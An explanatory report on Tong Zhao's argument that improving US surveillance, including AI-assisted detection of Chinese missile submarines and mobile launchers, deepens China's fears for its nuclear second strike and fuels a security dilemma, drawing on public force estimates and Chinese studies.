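# Tong Zhao on AI-Enabled Surveillance and China's Nuclear Second Strike

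## Nuclear retaliation, China's forces and Tong Zhao's argument

Tong Zhao is a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. He studies how Chinese experts and officials judge threats to their country's nuclear weapons. Part of his work concerns the fear that the United States could find and destroy so many of China's missile submarines and truck-borne missiles that little would remain for retaliation. Artificial intelligence may make these weapons easier to find. Zhao argues that the fear of losing them pushes China to protect them in ways that alarm Washington, and that American reactions then deepen the fear.

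### Retaliation and the arithmetic of hiding

A second strike is nuclear retaliation by a country that has already suffered a nuclear attack. A country has little reason to attack first if it expects enough warheads to be fired back, so deterrence depends on how many of the defender's weapons would survive. Survivability is the ability of a nuclear force to escape destruction and still deliver its weapons.

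Counterforce means attacking an opponent's nuclear weapons rather than its cities or industry. Counterforce and missile defence are both ways to pursue damage limitation, the broader aim of reducing the harm an opponent's nuclear strike could do. Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, writes that American officials treat damage limitation as a rational goal that superior forces make possible, while Beijing takes it as a sign that the United States prepares to fight nuclear wars. Beijing finds further proof in American scholarly debates about "nuclear primacy", the capability to disarm an opponent's nuclear forces, though Washington rejects that reading.

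China's declared policy is no first use, a pledge never to use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances. A government that keeps this pledge has to absorb a nuclear attack and then retaliate with whatever weapons survive. However, Chinese officials have said in private that China reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if conventional weapons hit its nuclear forces, according to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, a survey by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The survey still finds little evidence that the government has departed from the policy.

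A simple calculation shows why a small arsenal depends on staying hidden. If an attacker locates a fraction f of N launchers and destroys a fraction k of those it locates, N × (1 − f × k) launchers survive. With 100 launchers and both fractions at 90 percent, 19 survive. With both at 99 percent, only about two survive, and missile defences might stop some of their missiles. A force of 1,000 would still have about 20 launchers left at 99 percent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a modest gain in detection can eliminate most of a small arsenal's capacity to retaliate, and how a country can respond either by hiding its launchers better or by building more.

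Zhao's report on submarines, the Carnegie Endowment's *Tides of Change* (2018), quotes several very low Chinese estimates of how many of the country's nuclear weapons would survive an attack. Admiral Liu Huaqing, a vice chairman of China's top military body from 1989 to 1998, thought fewer than 10 percent of the land-based missiles would survive a large nuclear first strike. In 2011, other Chinese naval experts estimated that 5 to 10 percent of land-based and airborne weapons would survive, and as many as 90 percent of those at sea. Zhao points out that these naval figures were arguing for their own service's weapons, but he finds that many people outside the navy also worry about the land-based missiles.

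*Tides of Change* divides strategic stability into two parts. Crisis stability exists when a peacetime incident is unlikely to cause a military crisis accidentally and a country has no incentive to use nuclear weapons first during a conventional crisis. Arms-race stability exists when a country has no incentive to build up its nuclear forces or the conventional forces that support them. In theory, a survivable force helps with both, because a government sure of its second strike need not hurry in a crisis or keep adding weapons in peacetime. Zhao notes that the term reached Chinese strategists from the West only in recent decades. Their older usage meant a general balance between countries, including alliances and economic strength as well as arms, and he thinks this long kept Chinese analysts from examining the possible consequences of their own programmes.

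### China's nuclear force in 2026

In July 2026 Kristensen and colleagues estimated China's stockpile at approximately 600 warheads. Their detailed count comes to 620, with 601 assigned to operational forces and 19 for launchers not yet in service. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, also give a total of 620 for January 2026, about 20 more than a year earlier. The United States and Russia together hold around 83 percent of the world's usable warheads.

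Grouped by where the weapons sit, the estimates of Kristensen and colleagues look like this:

| Basing | Launchers | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Silos, intercontinental missiles | 343 | 221 |
| Mobile launchers, intercontinental missiles | 132 | 188 |
| Mobile launchers, intermediate-range missiles | 300 | 100 |
| Submarines | 72 tubes on 6 boats | 72 |
| Bombers | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 867 | 601 |

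Most of the silos are new. Since 2020 China has been digging 320 of them in three desert fields, at Yumen, Hami and Yulin, with the silos about three kilometres apart. Commercial satellites photograph them regularly, so secrecy about their location cannot protect the missiles. China has to rely instead on the number of silos, on distance (the fields lie beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles), and perhaps on launching before the incoming warheads land. The warhead figure for the silos is also the least certain in the table. The Pentagon reported in 2025 that China had probably loaded more than 100 of the silos, but Kristensen and colleagues found no widespread loading in commercial imagery. They can reproduce the Pentagon's total of more than 600 warheads only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos.

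The mobile missiles are launched from the large trucks that carry them. By this estimate, the DF-31A and DF-31AG carry one warhead each, and the newer DF-41 carries up to three. The DF-26 has a range of about 4,000 kilometres, so it can reach Guam and all of India but not the American mainland. It can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and the estimate assumes that only about a third of the launchers have a nuclear role.

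China bases its six SSBNs (nuclear-powered submarines that carry nuclear-armed ballistic missiles) on the southern island of Hainan. Each has 12 launch tubes. The fleet has moved to a longer-range missile, the JL-3, but its range of roughly 10,000 kilometres is still too short to hit the continental United States from the South China Sea. The submarines are also noisy by American and Russian standards. The air force has one publicly known nuclear unit, which has an estimated 20 H-6N bombers with one air-launched ballistic missile each.

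Mobile launchers and submarines, for which concealment matters most, account for 360 of the 601 warheads, or about 60 percent.

In peacetime China stores most of its warheads separately from its missiles. Kristensen and Korda think that perhaps 34 warheads at most were with operational forces in January 2026. Separate storage lowers the risk of accidents, but in a crisis crews have to bring warheads and missiles together, possibly while an opponent is watching. For submarines, *Tides of Change* warns that an enemy could detect such movements and mistake them for preparations to strike first. Kristensen and colleagues are less worried about surprise, because they expect a period of tension before any nuclear attack, long enough to fit the warheads to the missiles. They also think even a large nuclear power could not stop China from retaliating with at least some of the missiles in tunnels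 across its mountains. Their view is much more confident than the old Chinese estimates of 5 to 10 percent, though "some missiles" could still be very few.

All these numbers come from outsiders who combine satellite images with American government reports, and such estimates have been badly wrong before. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994, but in 2020 the Pentagon put the number in the low 200s.

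### Zhao's career and writings

The Carnegie Endowment's *Tong Zhao* page lists a first degree in physics and a master's in international relations, both from Tsinghua University in Beijing, and a doctorate in science, technology and international affairs from the Georgia Institute of Technology. Zhao has also worked in the foreign affairs office of Beijing's city government and held a nuclear security fellowship at Harvard. After Harvard he joined the Carnegie–Tsinghua Center for Global Policy in Beijing, where an early profile, ThinkInChina's *ZHAO Tong*, lists him as an associate. By February 2022, when NSI's *Tong Zhao Biography* (2022) was written, he was a senior fellow there. He has since moved to Washington.

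Zhao's work on submarines began with an essay in 2016, which he expanded into *Tides of Change* in October 2018. Zhao (2020) then turned to missile defence in *Narrowing the U.S.-China Gap on Missile Defense*, written while he was still in Beijing. In late 2021 he wrote a New York Times essay, *Why Is China Building Up Its Nuclear Arsenal?*, urging Washington to talk to Beijing about mutual vulnerability, the condition in which each country can retaliate against the other. He returned to politics as a cause of Chinese nuclear policy in a long report of July 2024, *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*. In July 2026 he sat on a panel about AI in nuclear weapon systems, which Kimball (2026) records in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*. *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* followed in September 2026.

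By Zhao's own account, US missile defence worries China more than detection does. Zhao and Stefanovich (2023), in *Missile Defense and the Strategic Relationship*, rank it above other US military capabilities as a potential threat to China's deterrent. The two worries are connected, because missile defence is far easier if a first strike has already destroyed most of the missiles.

For the submarine report, Zhao drew on Chinese military textbooks and journals, and on comments by Chinese experts at a 2015 workshop in Beijing. Much of what he reports is therefore other people's opinion, which he does not always share. For example, he sees some reason to think that Chinese fears for the land-based missiles are overstated, but he reports them because policymakers hold them and act on them.

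### The argument as a chain

The chain starts with better detection. *Tides of Change* describes how the United States and its allies are improving their anti-submarine warfare, which involves finding, following and, in war, attacking submarines. It adds that foreign forces could use unmanned systems to track and trail Chinese SSBNs. Chinese experts worry about the threat to land-based forces from a combination of space-based surveillance, precise conventional weapons and missile defence.

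This raises doubt in China that enough weapons would survive for a second strike. China can respond by building more missiles and surrounding its submarines with ships and aircraft, perhaps in a bastion, a protected sea area near home. Zhao thinks that under enough pressure, China might even reconsider its unconditional no-first-use pledge, or give submarine crews some authority to launch on their own in case an enemy cuts their communications.

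The same measures look like expansion to the United States and China's neighbours. A larger missile force may look like an attempt to reach parity with the United States, and warships guarding a submarine in the South China Sea may look like an attempt to control that sea. The United States responds with more anti-submarine forces and other countermeasures, which improve detection again and restart the cycle. In *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, Zhao calls this kind of pattern a security dilemma, in which the steps one side takes for its own safety make the other less safe and lead it to respond.

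Only part of this is a question of technology. How far away a sensor can detect a submarine and how often a satellite passes over a road are physical facts, though governments keep much of this information secret. Chinese doubt is a judgement about those facts, made with incomplete information, and it can be greater than the facts justify. Outsiders can see many of the results of China's protective measures, but they have to guess at the purpose. American alarm rests on that guess, and the countermeasures consist of ships, aircraft and sensors. A misperception can therefore lead a government to deploy new hardware.

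An American ability to hunt SSBNs would not prove that the United States plans to do so, and the same sensors are used against ordinary attack submarines. Zhao warns that China could mistake a hunt for attack submarines for a hunt for its nuclear deterrent. In his 2018 report, he proposed that the United States declare that it would not deliberately operate against Chinese SSBNs. He also criticises Beijing, saying that Chinese experts are so sure of their own defensive motives that they rarely notice how the submarine programme looks abroad.

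Protecting nuclear forces does not have to lead to an arms race. Zhao argues that survivable submarines would ease China's worries and weaken the case for a still larger arsenal. However, China's current submarines may not be survivable enough to have that effect.

### What AI could add to the search

ISR, short for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, means collecting and interpreting information about an opponent's forces. AI could help with the interpretation. It can sort through satellite images and pick out the few that may show a missile launcher for human analysts to check. It can also combine signals from many sensors, so that a vague shape on radar and a faint radio emission from the same valley are stronger evidence together than either is alone. And it can send a drone or a sharper camera to the spot before the launcher drives off. If a program examined a million truck-sized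 objects and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would produce 1,000 false alarms, against 132 real intercontinental launchers. A second sensor with the same error rate would cut the false alarms to about one if its errors were independent of the first sensor's, but a good decoy would fool both.

Such uses worry Chinese experts. According to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, they think that AI's ability to detect targets, sort data and speed up decisions could strengthen counterforce. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that The New York Times found similar fears in a review of more than 100 Chinese studies. Georgetown University's CSET, a centre that studies security and new technology, gave the example of an ISR system that would track Chinese mobile launchers autonomously, and advised military leaders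 to weigh the drawbacks before developing one. The example is not evidence that such a system exists. Software also needs a signal to work on, and there may be very little under water. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) concludes that, for now, physics keeps the seas far from transparent.

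## Submarines: what Zhao's 2018 report says about their vulnerability

Sound is the main way to detect a submerged submarine. Light and radar fade within a short distance in seawater, but low-pitched noise from pumps, gears and propellers can travel many kilometres. Zhao's argument in *Tides of Change* therefore depends heavily on how loud China's missile submarines are.

### The noise of the Type 094

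There is little public information about the Type 094, the class that makes up China's present SSBN fleet. In 2009 the US Office of Naval Intelligence judged it noisier than the Delta III, a Russian missile submarine developed in the 1970s. Wu Riqiang, a scholar at Renmin University in Beijing, used open sources to estimate its noise around 100 hertz, a common measure of quietness. He estimated that the Type 094 is significantly louder than Russia's later Delta IV, which is louder than the American Ohio class.

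A standard formula shows why this matters. Someone who listens without sending out a pulse can detect a submarine when

SL − TL − NL + G ≥ D

Here, all in decibels, SL is the submarine's noise, TL is the sound lost on the way to the listener, NL is the background noise, G is the gain from a better sensor or better processing, and D is the margin the listener needs to declare a detection. If sound spreads evenly in every direction, 10 extra decibels of submarine noise roughly triple the detection range, and 20 extra decibels increase it tenfold. Ten extra decibels of background noise cut the range to about a third. Real seas bend and scatter sound, so these figures are only a first approximation.

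Wu used the background noise level of the continental shelf in the northern South China Sea, which is usually much higher than that of the deep ocean. Zhao points out that the same submarine could be heard from farther away in deep water. Wu also assumed a speed of 4 to 8 knots. Most Chinese experts agree that SSBNs patrol that slowly, but others say they patrol at 15 or 16 knots. A propeller starts to produce bubbles that collapse noisily at about 8 to 10 knots, so if the second group is right, Wu's estimate understates how easily the submarine can be detected.

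Later boats may be quieter. Photographs of one showed so many changes that some Chinese analysts called it a new class, the 094A. Zhao thinks the large missile compartment and the many flood openings in the hull limit such improvements. He is also wary of Rear Admiral Ma Weiming's 2017 claim on state television that China's newest submarine propulsion was more than ten years ahead of America's. If the claim is true, though, the submarines could soon become much quieter. The evidence on noise is old, and firmer for the first boats of the class than for the latest.

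### Missile range, straits and hydrophones

In 2018 the Type 094 submarine carried the JL-2 missile, which had a range of 7,200 kilometres. From Chinese coastal waters the missile could reach Guam but not the continental United States. Seattle is about 7,700 kilometres from Tokyo, so a submarine would have to sail past Japan to threaten even the north-western corner of the mainland.

To reach the open Pacific, a Chinese missile submarine would have to cross the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan past Taiwan to the northern Philippines. The chain has few suitable passages, among them the Miyako Strait and the Bashi Channel, and the United States and its partners watch them closely. Soviet submarines heading into the Atlantic had a much wider gap to pass through, between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. A submarine also tends to travel faster in transit than on patrol, which makes it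 louder where the sensors are densest.

Some of those sensors are hydrophones, microphones fixed under water. Zhao cites reports that the American network now extends south of the Philippines to Indonesia and then north to India's Andaman Islands, a line known as the Fish Hook. He also cites reports that Japanese, Taiwanese and American forces followed a Type 091 attack submarine on its way home from the Pacific in 2004, and that Japan detected a submerged Type 093 near the disputed Senkaku (Diaoyu) Islands in January 2018. The second case is better evidence that the Type 094 could be detected, because the Type 093 may be about as noisy. These cases don't show how often detection succeeds, because nobody can count the submarines that went unnoticed.

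Three Chinese naval officers have since described the problem themselves, writing in November 2023 in *Military Art*, an internal military journal, that American surveillance leaves Chinese submarines highly exposed even in peacetime. *Exposed Undersea* (Martinson, 2025) examines their article, which is not an official assessment and covers submarines in general rather than SSBNs alone. Martinson, a professor at the US Naval War College, still takes it seriously because the officers' views draw on classified intelligence and they were writing for colleagues. The officers also saw weaknesses in the American system. The western Pacific is enormous, and they thought the whole network might stop working if it lost enough of its parts.

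Following a submarine for weeks is harder than detecting it once. Some American experts estimate from Cold War experience that a navy needs five attack submarines for every SSBN it wants to track, allowing for transit, training and maintenance. Tracking one to three Chinese SSBNs on patrol would therefore require five to fifteen American attack submarines. This estimate assumes that the attack submarines detect each SSBN near its port. During the Cold War, the US Navy had far more trouble finding Soviet SSBNs that had already reached their patrol areas.

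### Open-ocean patrols or a bastion

If China could build quiet enough submarines, it would have good reasons to send them into the open Pacific. From there, they could launch missiles from unexpected directions, with shorter flight times and a better chance of getting past missile defences, and they would need few escorts. Many Chinese strategists regard such patrols as the long-term goal. Zhao considers a bastion in the South China Sea the best short-term option for the Type 094.

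The sea's northern and central parts are deep enough for large submarines. Layers of water with different temperatures and salinity block some of the sound, and merchant traffic masks more of it. Aircraft and warships based nearby can protect the submarines, and the short distance makes it easier to send them orders and supplies.

But the noise that hides a Chinese submarine also hides the American attack submarine looking for it. The Soviet Union placed its bastions in remote waters such as the Sea of Okhotsk, whereas about a third of the world's shipping crosses the South China Sea. In a war, the United States and its allies would want attack submarines there to protect their sea routes, and these would endanger Chinese SSBNs even without orders to hunt them. If Washington knew the launch area, it would also know where to concentrate its missile-defence radars. And the JL-2 missile could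 not reach the American mainland from the part of the bastion where submarines were safest, so in a serious crisis China might have felt compelled to send them out through the straits.

China has been developing its own acoustic surveillance in these waters. Clark (2025) describes a project, first unveiled by a state shipbuilder in 2015, that connects seabed hydrophones, acoustic buoys and autonomous vehicles with command centres on Hainan and military outposts on reefs farther south. Such a network could warn an SSBN of an approaching hunter, but it would not make the SSBN quieter.

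### Unmanned vessels outside the harbour

Zhao devotes a chapter of *Tides of Change* to unmanned and autonomous vessels, though he does not discuss AI by name. One of his examples is Sea Hunter, an uncrewed American surface vessel built to trail submarines. It has a reported range of 10,000 nautical miles at 12 knots, or almost five weeks of continuous travel. By 2018 it had completed its first sea trials and been transferred to the US Navy.

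Chinese analysts worried more about the U.S. Navy's 2004 plan for underwater drones. One of its missions, "hold at risk", included monitoring every submarine that left a port or passed through a narrow strait. The presumed purpose was to trail each submarine from then on and, if necessary, destroy it.

RAND, an American research organisation, explored how this might work in a 2009 study that the Navy sponsored. It considered one or more drones patrolling secretly near an enemy base. Its hypothetical example was Jianggezhuang on the Yellow Sea, where satellites have often photographed Chinese SSBNs. RAND concluded that a drone moving at half a knot could form an effective barrier if it could detect and identify a submarine an eighth of a nautical mile (about 230 metres) away.

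That is a very short range. Closing a gap of ten nautical miles would take 40 drones side by side, each covering 230 metres in both directions. The idea makes sense at a harbour mouth, where every submarine has to pass, and much less in open water. The study analysed a possible mission and is not evidence that American drones have ever waited outside Jianggezhuang.

Drones can also help the submarine. Chinese experts have suggested using them to listen ahead for hunters, to relay messages so that the submarine can stay deep, or to imitate its sound and draw pursuers away. But a large escort of drones might reveal roughly where the submarine is. Zhao saw no clear evidence that unmanned technology favours the hunter overall, but he expected China to be at a disadvantage at first, because Chinese experts still described a large technical gap in 2012.

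That gap has since reversed for extra-large underwater drones. According to Sullivan (2026), China now leads the United States, with at least five models in service or active development. Their intended missions include hunting submarines and weakening the American undersea surveillance system.

### What could go wrong in a crisis

Strategic anti-submarine warfare deliberately hunts ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs), while tactical anti-submarine warfare targets other submarines. An observer may be unable to tell the two apart. Chinese SSBNs and attack submarines use the same base on Hainan, and a commander who encounters an unidentified submarine in wartime is unlikely to find out what it carries before firing. An American effort to protect an aircraft carrier from attack submarines could therefore look to Beijing like the start of an attack on its nuclear deterrent.

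Some Chinese commentators have proposed putting conventional missiles on SSBNs as well, partly because they wrongly believe that America's next SSBN will carry them. In 2018 this was not government policy. If it became policy, the United States would have a military reason to attack the submarines that China keeps for retaliation.

Communications are another weak point. Very-low-frequency radio can reach a submerged submarine, and China reportedly finished its first military station of this kind in 2009. But an enemy can bomb a transmitter on land or shoot down a relay aircraft, and a submarine has to come close to the surface to use a satellite. American experts also believe that China's SSBNs share some communications with its attack submarines. If so, a strike meant to cut off the attack submarines could cut off the SSBNs too, and their commanders might take the loss of contact for the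 first stage of a disarming attack. Zhao mentions reports that American aircraft once jammed a Chinese nuclear submarine during an exercise in the Yellow Sea. The account is undated and the Chinese website that carried it has removed it, so it is better evidence that the Chinese worry about jamming than that American aircraft jam their submarines.

Zhao is concerned that unreliable communications could put pressure on China to give submarine crews some launch authority in advance, which would make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. China's policy reserves the decision for the Central Military Commission, its top military body, and Zhao does not report that this has changed. An American crew cannot fire until it receives a code that opens the safe holding the launch keys. A British captain who concludes that the country has been destroyed opens a letter from the prime minister,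 which may leave the decision to him.

China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first would come under similar strain. If a conventional torpedo sank an SSBN, the pledge would rule out a nuclear response. Zhao says Beijing knows this could encourage enemies to trail its submarines closely. But if China loosened the pledge to deter them, they would have a stronger reason to sink the submarines early.

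An incident in December 2016 shows how such a confrontation might begin. A Chinese naval ship seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea while the crew of the US survey ship operating it protested nearby. Some Chinese analysts later argued that China seized the drone to stop work that might threaten SSBNs. An account run by the overseas edition of the *People's Daily* claimed that China had a right to seize unmanned craft at sea because no international law governed them.

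The two navies had agreed on rules for chance meetings, but those rules rely on crews who can signal by radio, light or flag. A commander who finds a drone near an SSBN cannot easily ask what it is doing. He can leave it alone, which may endanger the submarine, or he can capture or destroy it. A capture in 2016 led to a diplomatic quarrel, but in a crisis Washington might treat the same act as a use of force.

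### Does the United States intend to hunt them?

According to Zhao, the mainstream view among Washington analysts is that the United States should not try to undermine China's second strike and very likely could not eliminate it anyway. The Obama administration committed itself in writing to strategic stability with China, which Beijing took as more or less a promise to leave its second strike alone. The Trump administration made no such explicit pledge to China in its nuclear policy of February 2018, although it had said in its security strategy two months earlier that missile defence was not meant to upset stability.

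James Fanell, a former intelligence director of the US Pacific Fleet, told Congress in 2018 that the Navy must follow every Chinese SSBN on patrol, closely enough to sink it if it tried to launch at the United States. The Navy had also publicized its use of attack submarines to track Chinese SSBNs. Zhao adds that American crews spent decades learning to trail Soviet missile submarines and might do the same to Chinese ones by default unless political leaders told them not to.

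Fanell had left his post and was not stating policy. But the evidence as a whole suggests that the US Navy was interested in strategic anti-submarine warfare and practised it to some extent, while civilian leaders had made no clear decision about it. A Chinese planner could reasonably worry about that without believing that the United States had a settled plan to disarm China.

### A new missile on the same class of submarine

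The JL-3 has partly eased the problem of range since 2018. Outside estimates put its range at roughly 10,000 kilometres, which would still leave a submarine near Hainan about 1,000 kilometres too far from Seattle. The submarine would come within range only after passing through the Bashi Channel. The northern Yellow Sea is much closer to Seattle, at about 8,500 kilometres, so a submarine there could threaten the north-western United States without crossing the island chain. However, Zhao considers the Yellow Sea rather shallow for nuclear submarines.

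On 6 July 2026 a Chinese nuclear submarine fired a missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific. Guo and Liang (2026), in *PLA Navy conducts test launch of strategic missile by submarine*, quote a Chinese military expert, Zhang Junshe, who believes it was the submarine missile China showed at a parade in September 2025. He said its range was probably more than 8,000 kilometres. That minimum is consistent with the higher estimate, but a missile with a range of only 8,000 kilometres could not reach Seattle even from the Yellow Sea. Hill (2026), in *China test launches strategic SLBM*, reports that several governments in the region condemned the test.

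The launch is good evidence that the submarine and its missile work, but not that the submarine could reach a firing position undetected in a war. China needs quieter submarines for that, and the Type 096, which the Pentagon had expected China to start building in the early 2020s, is not yet part of the fleet.

### The 5 percent simulation

In August 2025 a team led by Meng Hao, an engineer at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute, published a study of an AI system for hunting submarines. According to Chen's *AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%*, the system combines data from sonar buoys dropped by helicopters, underwater sensors, radar, and measurements of temperature and salinity. It uses the data to build a live picture of the sea and recommend what the crew should do next. The team also designed it to cope with zigzag courses, decoys and drones. In computer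 simulations it located the target about 95 percent of the time, and the 5 percent in the title is the remaining chance of escape.

Simulated results call for caution because they depend on the programmers' assumptions about the ocean, the submarine and the decoys. A success rate also means little without a false alarm rate, because a program that flagged every patch of water would never miss a submarine. A helicopter covers only a small area, so its crew usually needs other information about where to start searching.

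In DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025), Paul Schmitt of the US Naval War College, speaking for himself, agrees that AI could make hunting submarines more successful by evaluating data from many sensors, but says the complex underwater environment makes this hard in practice. He thinks it is optimistic to expect a fully networked system for now, because submarines and the means of detecting them keep improving in response to each other. *China Claims Artificial Intelligence Breakthrough Threatening the Stealth of US Nuclear Submarines*, in the trade publication Army Recognition, notes that such papers also serve to display Chinese technical strength. Kirchberger (2023) writes in *China's Submarine Industrial Base* that Beijing routinely spreads disinformation about its progress in advanced weapons.

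The system is also meant for Chinese forces to use against foreign submarines, so it does not show what the United States can do. It matters to Zhao's argument indirectly, because if the method worked, the US Navy could presumably use something like it against submarines louder than its own.

### What AI cannot yet change

In the formula for detection, AI can raise G by finding faint patterns in the noise, or lower D by letting operators trust a weaker signal, but it cannot make the submarine louder or the sea quieter. Suppose better software were worth 5 decibels. With simple spreading, every detection range would grow by a factor of about 1.8. A sensor that could detect a loud submarine at 50 kilometres would now detect it at almost 90, and one that could detect a quiet submarine at 1 kilometre would now detect it at 1.8. These numbers are invented, but they show that the same improvement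 adds far more to the area a sensor can search when the submarine is loud. AI would therefore increase the Type 094's existing exposure.

A lower threshold also causes more false alarms from whales, wrecks and merchant ships. Asianet Newsable's *AI breakthrough helps China detect real submarines* (2025) reports on a Chinese system that distinguished real submarines from decoys with 92.2 percent accuracy. That could be very useful in a torpedo with only a few objects in front of it. If a surveillance network made the same proportion of errors on 1,000 sounds, only one of them from a submarine, it would send aircraft after about 78 false contacts.

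Software also needs current data on the water, since temperature and salinity determine the path sound takes. Kirchberger (2023) told a US congressional commission that even routine submarine operations require detailed data on the seafloor, water layers and background noise. Networks in which many scattered sensors share echoes almost instantly were still in development at that time. The need for data on the underwater environment helps explain why survey ships and drones near Hainan make China nervous even when they are not following anything.

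China can also use AI to protect its submarines. The Chinese officers whom Martinson describes want it to help find and disable parts of the American surveillance network. Wong's *PLA Navy drill uses AI to trim warship's magnetic field* reports that the Chinese navy has also tried AI in an exercise to reduce a ship's magnetic field, a technique that could help submarines evade magnetic sensors.

Zhao noted in 2018 that most American experts rejected some Western analysts' prediction that new technology would make the oceans "effectively transparent", and that most Chinese experts did not expect drones and better sensors to overturn the balance under water. The Brookings study of 2026 still finds the seas far from transparent. But China's submarines have to leave a known harbour, and from the South China Sea they have to pass through a watched strait before their missiles can reach the American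 mainland. Short-range sensors and imperfect software are most useful in such narrow places, so the Type 094 could be in serious danger long before anyone can search the open Pacific.

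## Mobile missiles: Chinese fears of AI-assisted tracking

Seawater hides submarines, but satellites and aircraft can photograph a missile truck whenever it is in the open. Its safety therefore depends on moving often, parking under cover and looking like other traffic. China relies on these trucks far more than on submarines. Kristensen and colleagues count four times as many warheads for its mobile missiles as for its submarines.

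### Zhao's own statements

Zhao's recorded statements on AI and missile tracking are brief. In *Tides of Change*, he did not list AI among the threats to land-based missiles. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), a group of former officials and scholars to which he belongs, lists a 21 September 2024 item titled *Why US-China Rivalry 'Impedes' Global Efforts to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, but that title concerns regulation, not missile tracking.

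In his spring 2026 Foreign Affairs essay, *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe*, Zhao explains China's nuclear programme partly as a reaction to perceived threats. He writes that "perceptions matter just as much as reality, perhaps more" when discussing the fear that the other side will use nuclear weapons first. The same reasoning could apply to AI, though the essay does not mention AI or the tracking of launchers.

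The panel Zhao joined on 14 July 2026 was part of an assembly of Nobel laureates in Castel Gandolfo, Italy. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) describes the panel's topic as ranging from the instability that AI could bring to nuclear forces to the prospects for arms control. Neither APLN's account of the meeting nor Kimball's later article quotes Zhao. The assembly ended with a collective declaration calling for meaningful human control over nuclear decisions, but it doesn't show what Zhao told the panel.

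### More than a hundred Chinese studies

Chinese researchers have written much more on the subject. Chris Buckley, chief China correspondent of The New York Times, reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies in an article published on 23 November 2026. Stanciuc reports that Buckley also spoke to experts and former US officials. The studies came from both civilian and military institutes, according to *بكين تدق ناقوس الخطر.. «خوارزميات» واشنطن تزلزل الردع النووي* (2026), an Al Bayan article that retells the review in Arabic.

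The researchers fear that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster, leaving too few to hit back. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told Buckley that Beijing sees AI as making it much harder for the missiles to survive. In Al Bayan's version, he also warned that Washington might become able to strike as soon as it saw a missile move. A launcher's mobility, its main advantage, would then become a liability, because leaving its shelter would expose it. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said the American lead in advanced chips adds to the worry.

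The idea is older than these papers. CSET examined 58 articles published between 2016 and 2020 by Chinese officers, defence engineers and academics, and found that these writers already expected AI to improve the detection and targeting of military forces. They were optimistic about using machine learning to track or strike an opponent, so Chinese authors now fear the United States will gain some of the same capabilities they had hoped AI would give China.

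Chinese writers disagree about the threat drones pose to nuclear forces. The Jamestown Foundation describes a 2021 commentary in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, which warned that drone swarms could get through layered air defences and destroy nuclear forces before those forces could retaliate. A 2020 Chinese journal article was more sceptical. It argued that drones have a shorter range than ballistic missiles, that their conventional payloads do little damage to a reinforced silo, and that mountain caves and remote terrain limit their ability to hunt launchers. Al Bayan reports that a 2026 study from two Chinese military institutes warned against relying on AI too hastily, because the software could amplify false data in a crisis and lead commanders into disastrous decisions.

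Buckley's review is good evidence that the worry is widespread in Chinese military research, but much weaker evidence of what China's leaders believe. Researchers may exaggerate a threat to win money or attention, just as the naval experts of 2011 had reason to favour submarines. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, wrote to Buckley that the risks weigh heavily in Beijing. That comes closer to a claim about leaders, but Sun is not a government spokesman.

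China's official position is more general. A government white paper that Jiang (2026) discusses lists AI, along with missile defence, outer space and cyberspace, as a source of new shocks to strategic stability. Jiang writes that Beijing objects mainly to the unilateralism of specific countries, not to the technologies themselves.

The papers also cannot establish what American systems can do. Their authors presumably have little access to secret American programmes and rely largely on what Americans publish, including officials' hopes and contractors' advertising. If many papers draw on the same few American sources, they are not independent evidence.

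### The 90-second claim

Buckley cites two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing, the Chinese military's leading research institute. They wrote that AI could let the United States cut its nuclear decision-making time from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less.

The sentence is about how quickly the United States "could" make a decision, and doesn't measure an existing system. Al Bayan presents the same figure as the time left for decisions in a nuclear crisis generally, and says this would force China's leaders to choose between launching on warning and risking the whole arsenal. But a faster American decision wouldn't shorten a missile's flight time, and China's time to react depends mostly on when it detects an attack and how long the weapons take to arrive.

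An attacker planning a first strike can take weeks to decide, so saving 15 minutes would hardly matter against a silo. It could matter a great deal against a truck just spotted on a road, because the truck will soon move. The claim is therefore more relevant to mobile missiles than to most of China's other nuclear weapons.

A wrong figure could still influence Chinese planning. Horowitz (2026) argues in the *Texas National Security Review* that states with less confidence in their second strike are more likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways that raise the risk of escalation at machine speed, though he says it is still early to be certain. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Jamestown Foundation points out that this agreement leaves many uses of AI open, including processing early-warning data and autonomous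 targeting.

### How quickly a sighting goes out of date

A calculation can show how hard it is to track a truck. The figures here and in the next part are this report's own illustration, not data about any real launcher or American system.

Suppose a satellite loses sight of a launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour. After t minutes, the launcher could be anywhere within t kilometres of where it was last seen, a circle of π × t² square kilometres. That area grows with the square of the delay, from about 79 square kilometres after 5 minutes to about 2,830 after 30 minutes.

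If one nuclear warhead could destroy a launcher anywhere within 3 kilometres, it would cover about 28 square kilometres. Covering the smaller circle would take at least three warheads, and the larger at least 100. The actual numbers would be higher because round blast areas have to overlap to leave no gaps. A conventional bomb destroys a far smaller area, so an attacker would need to know the truck's exact position at the moment of impact.

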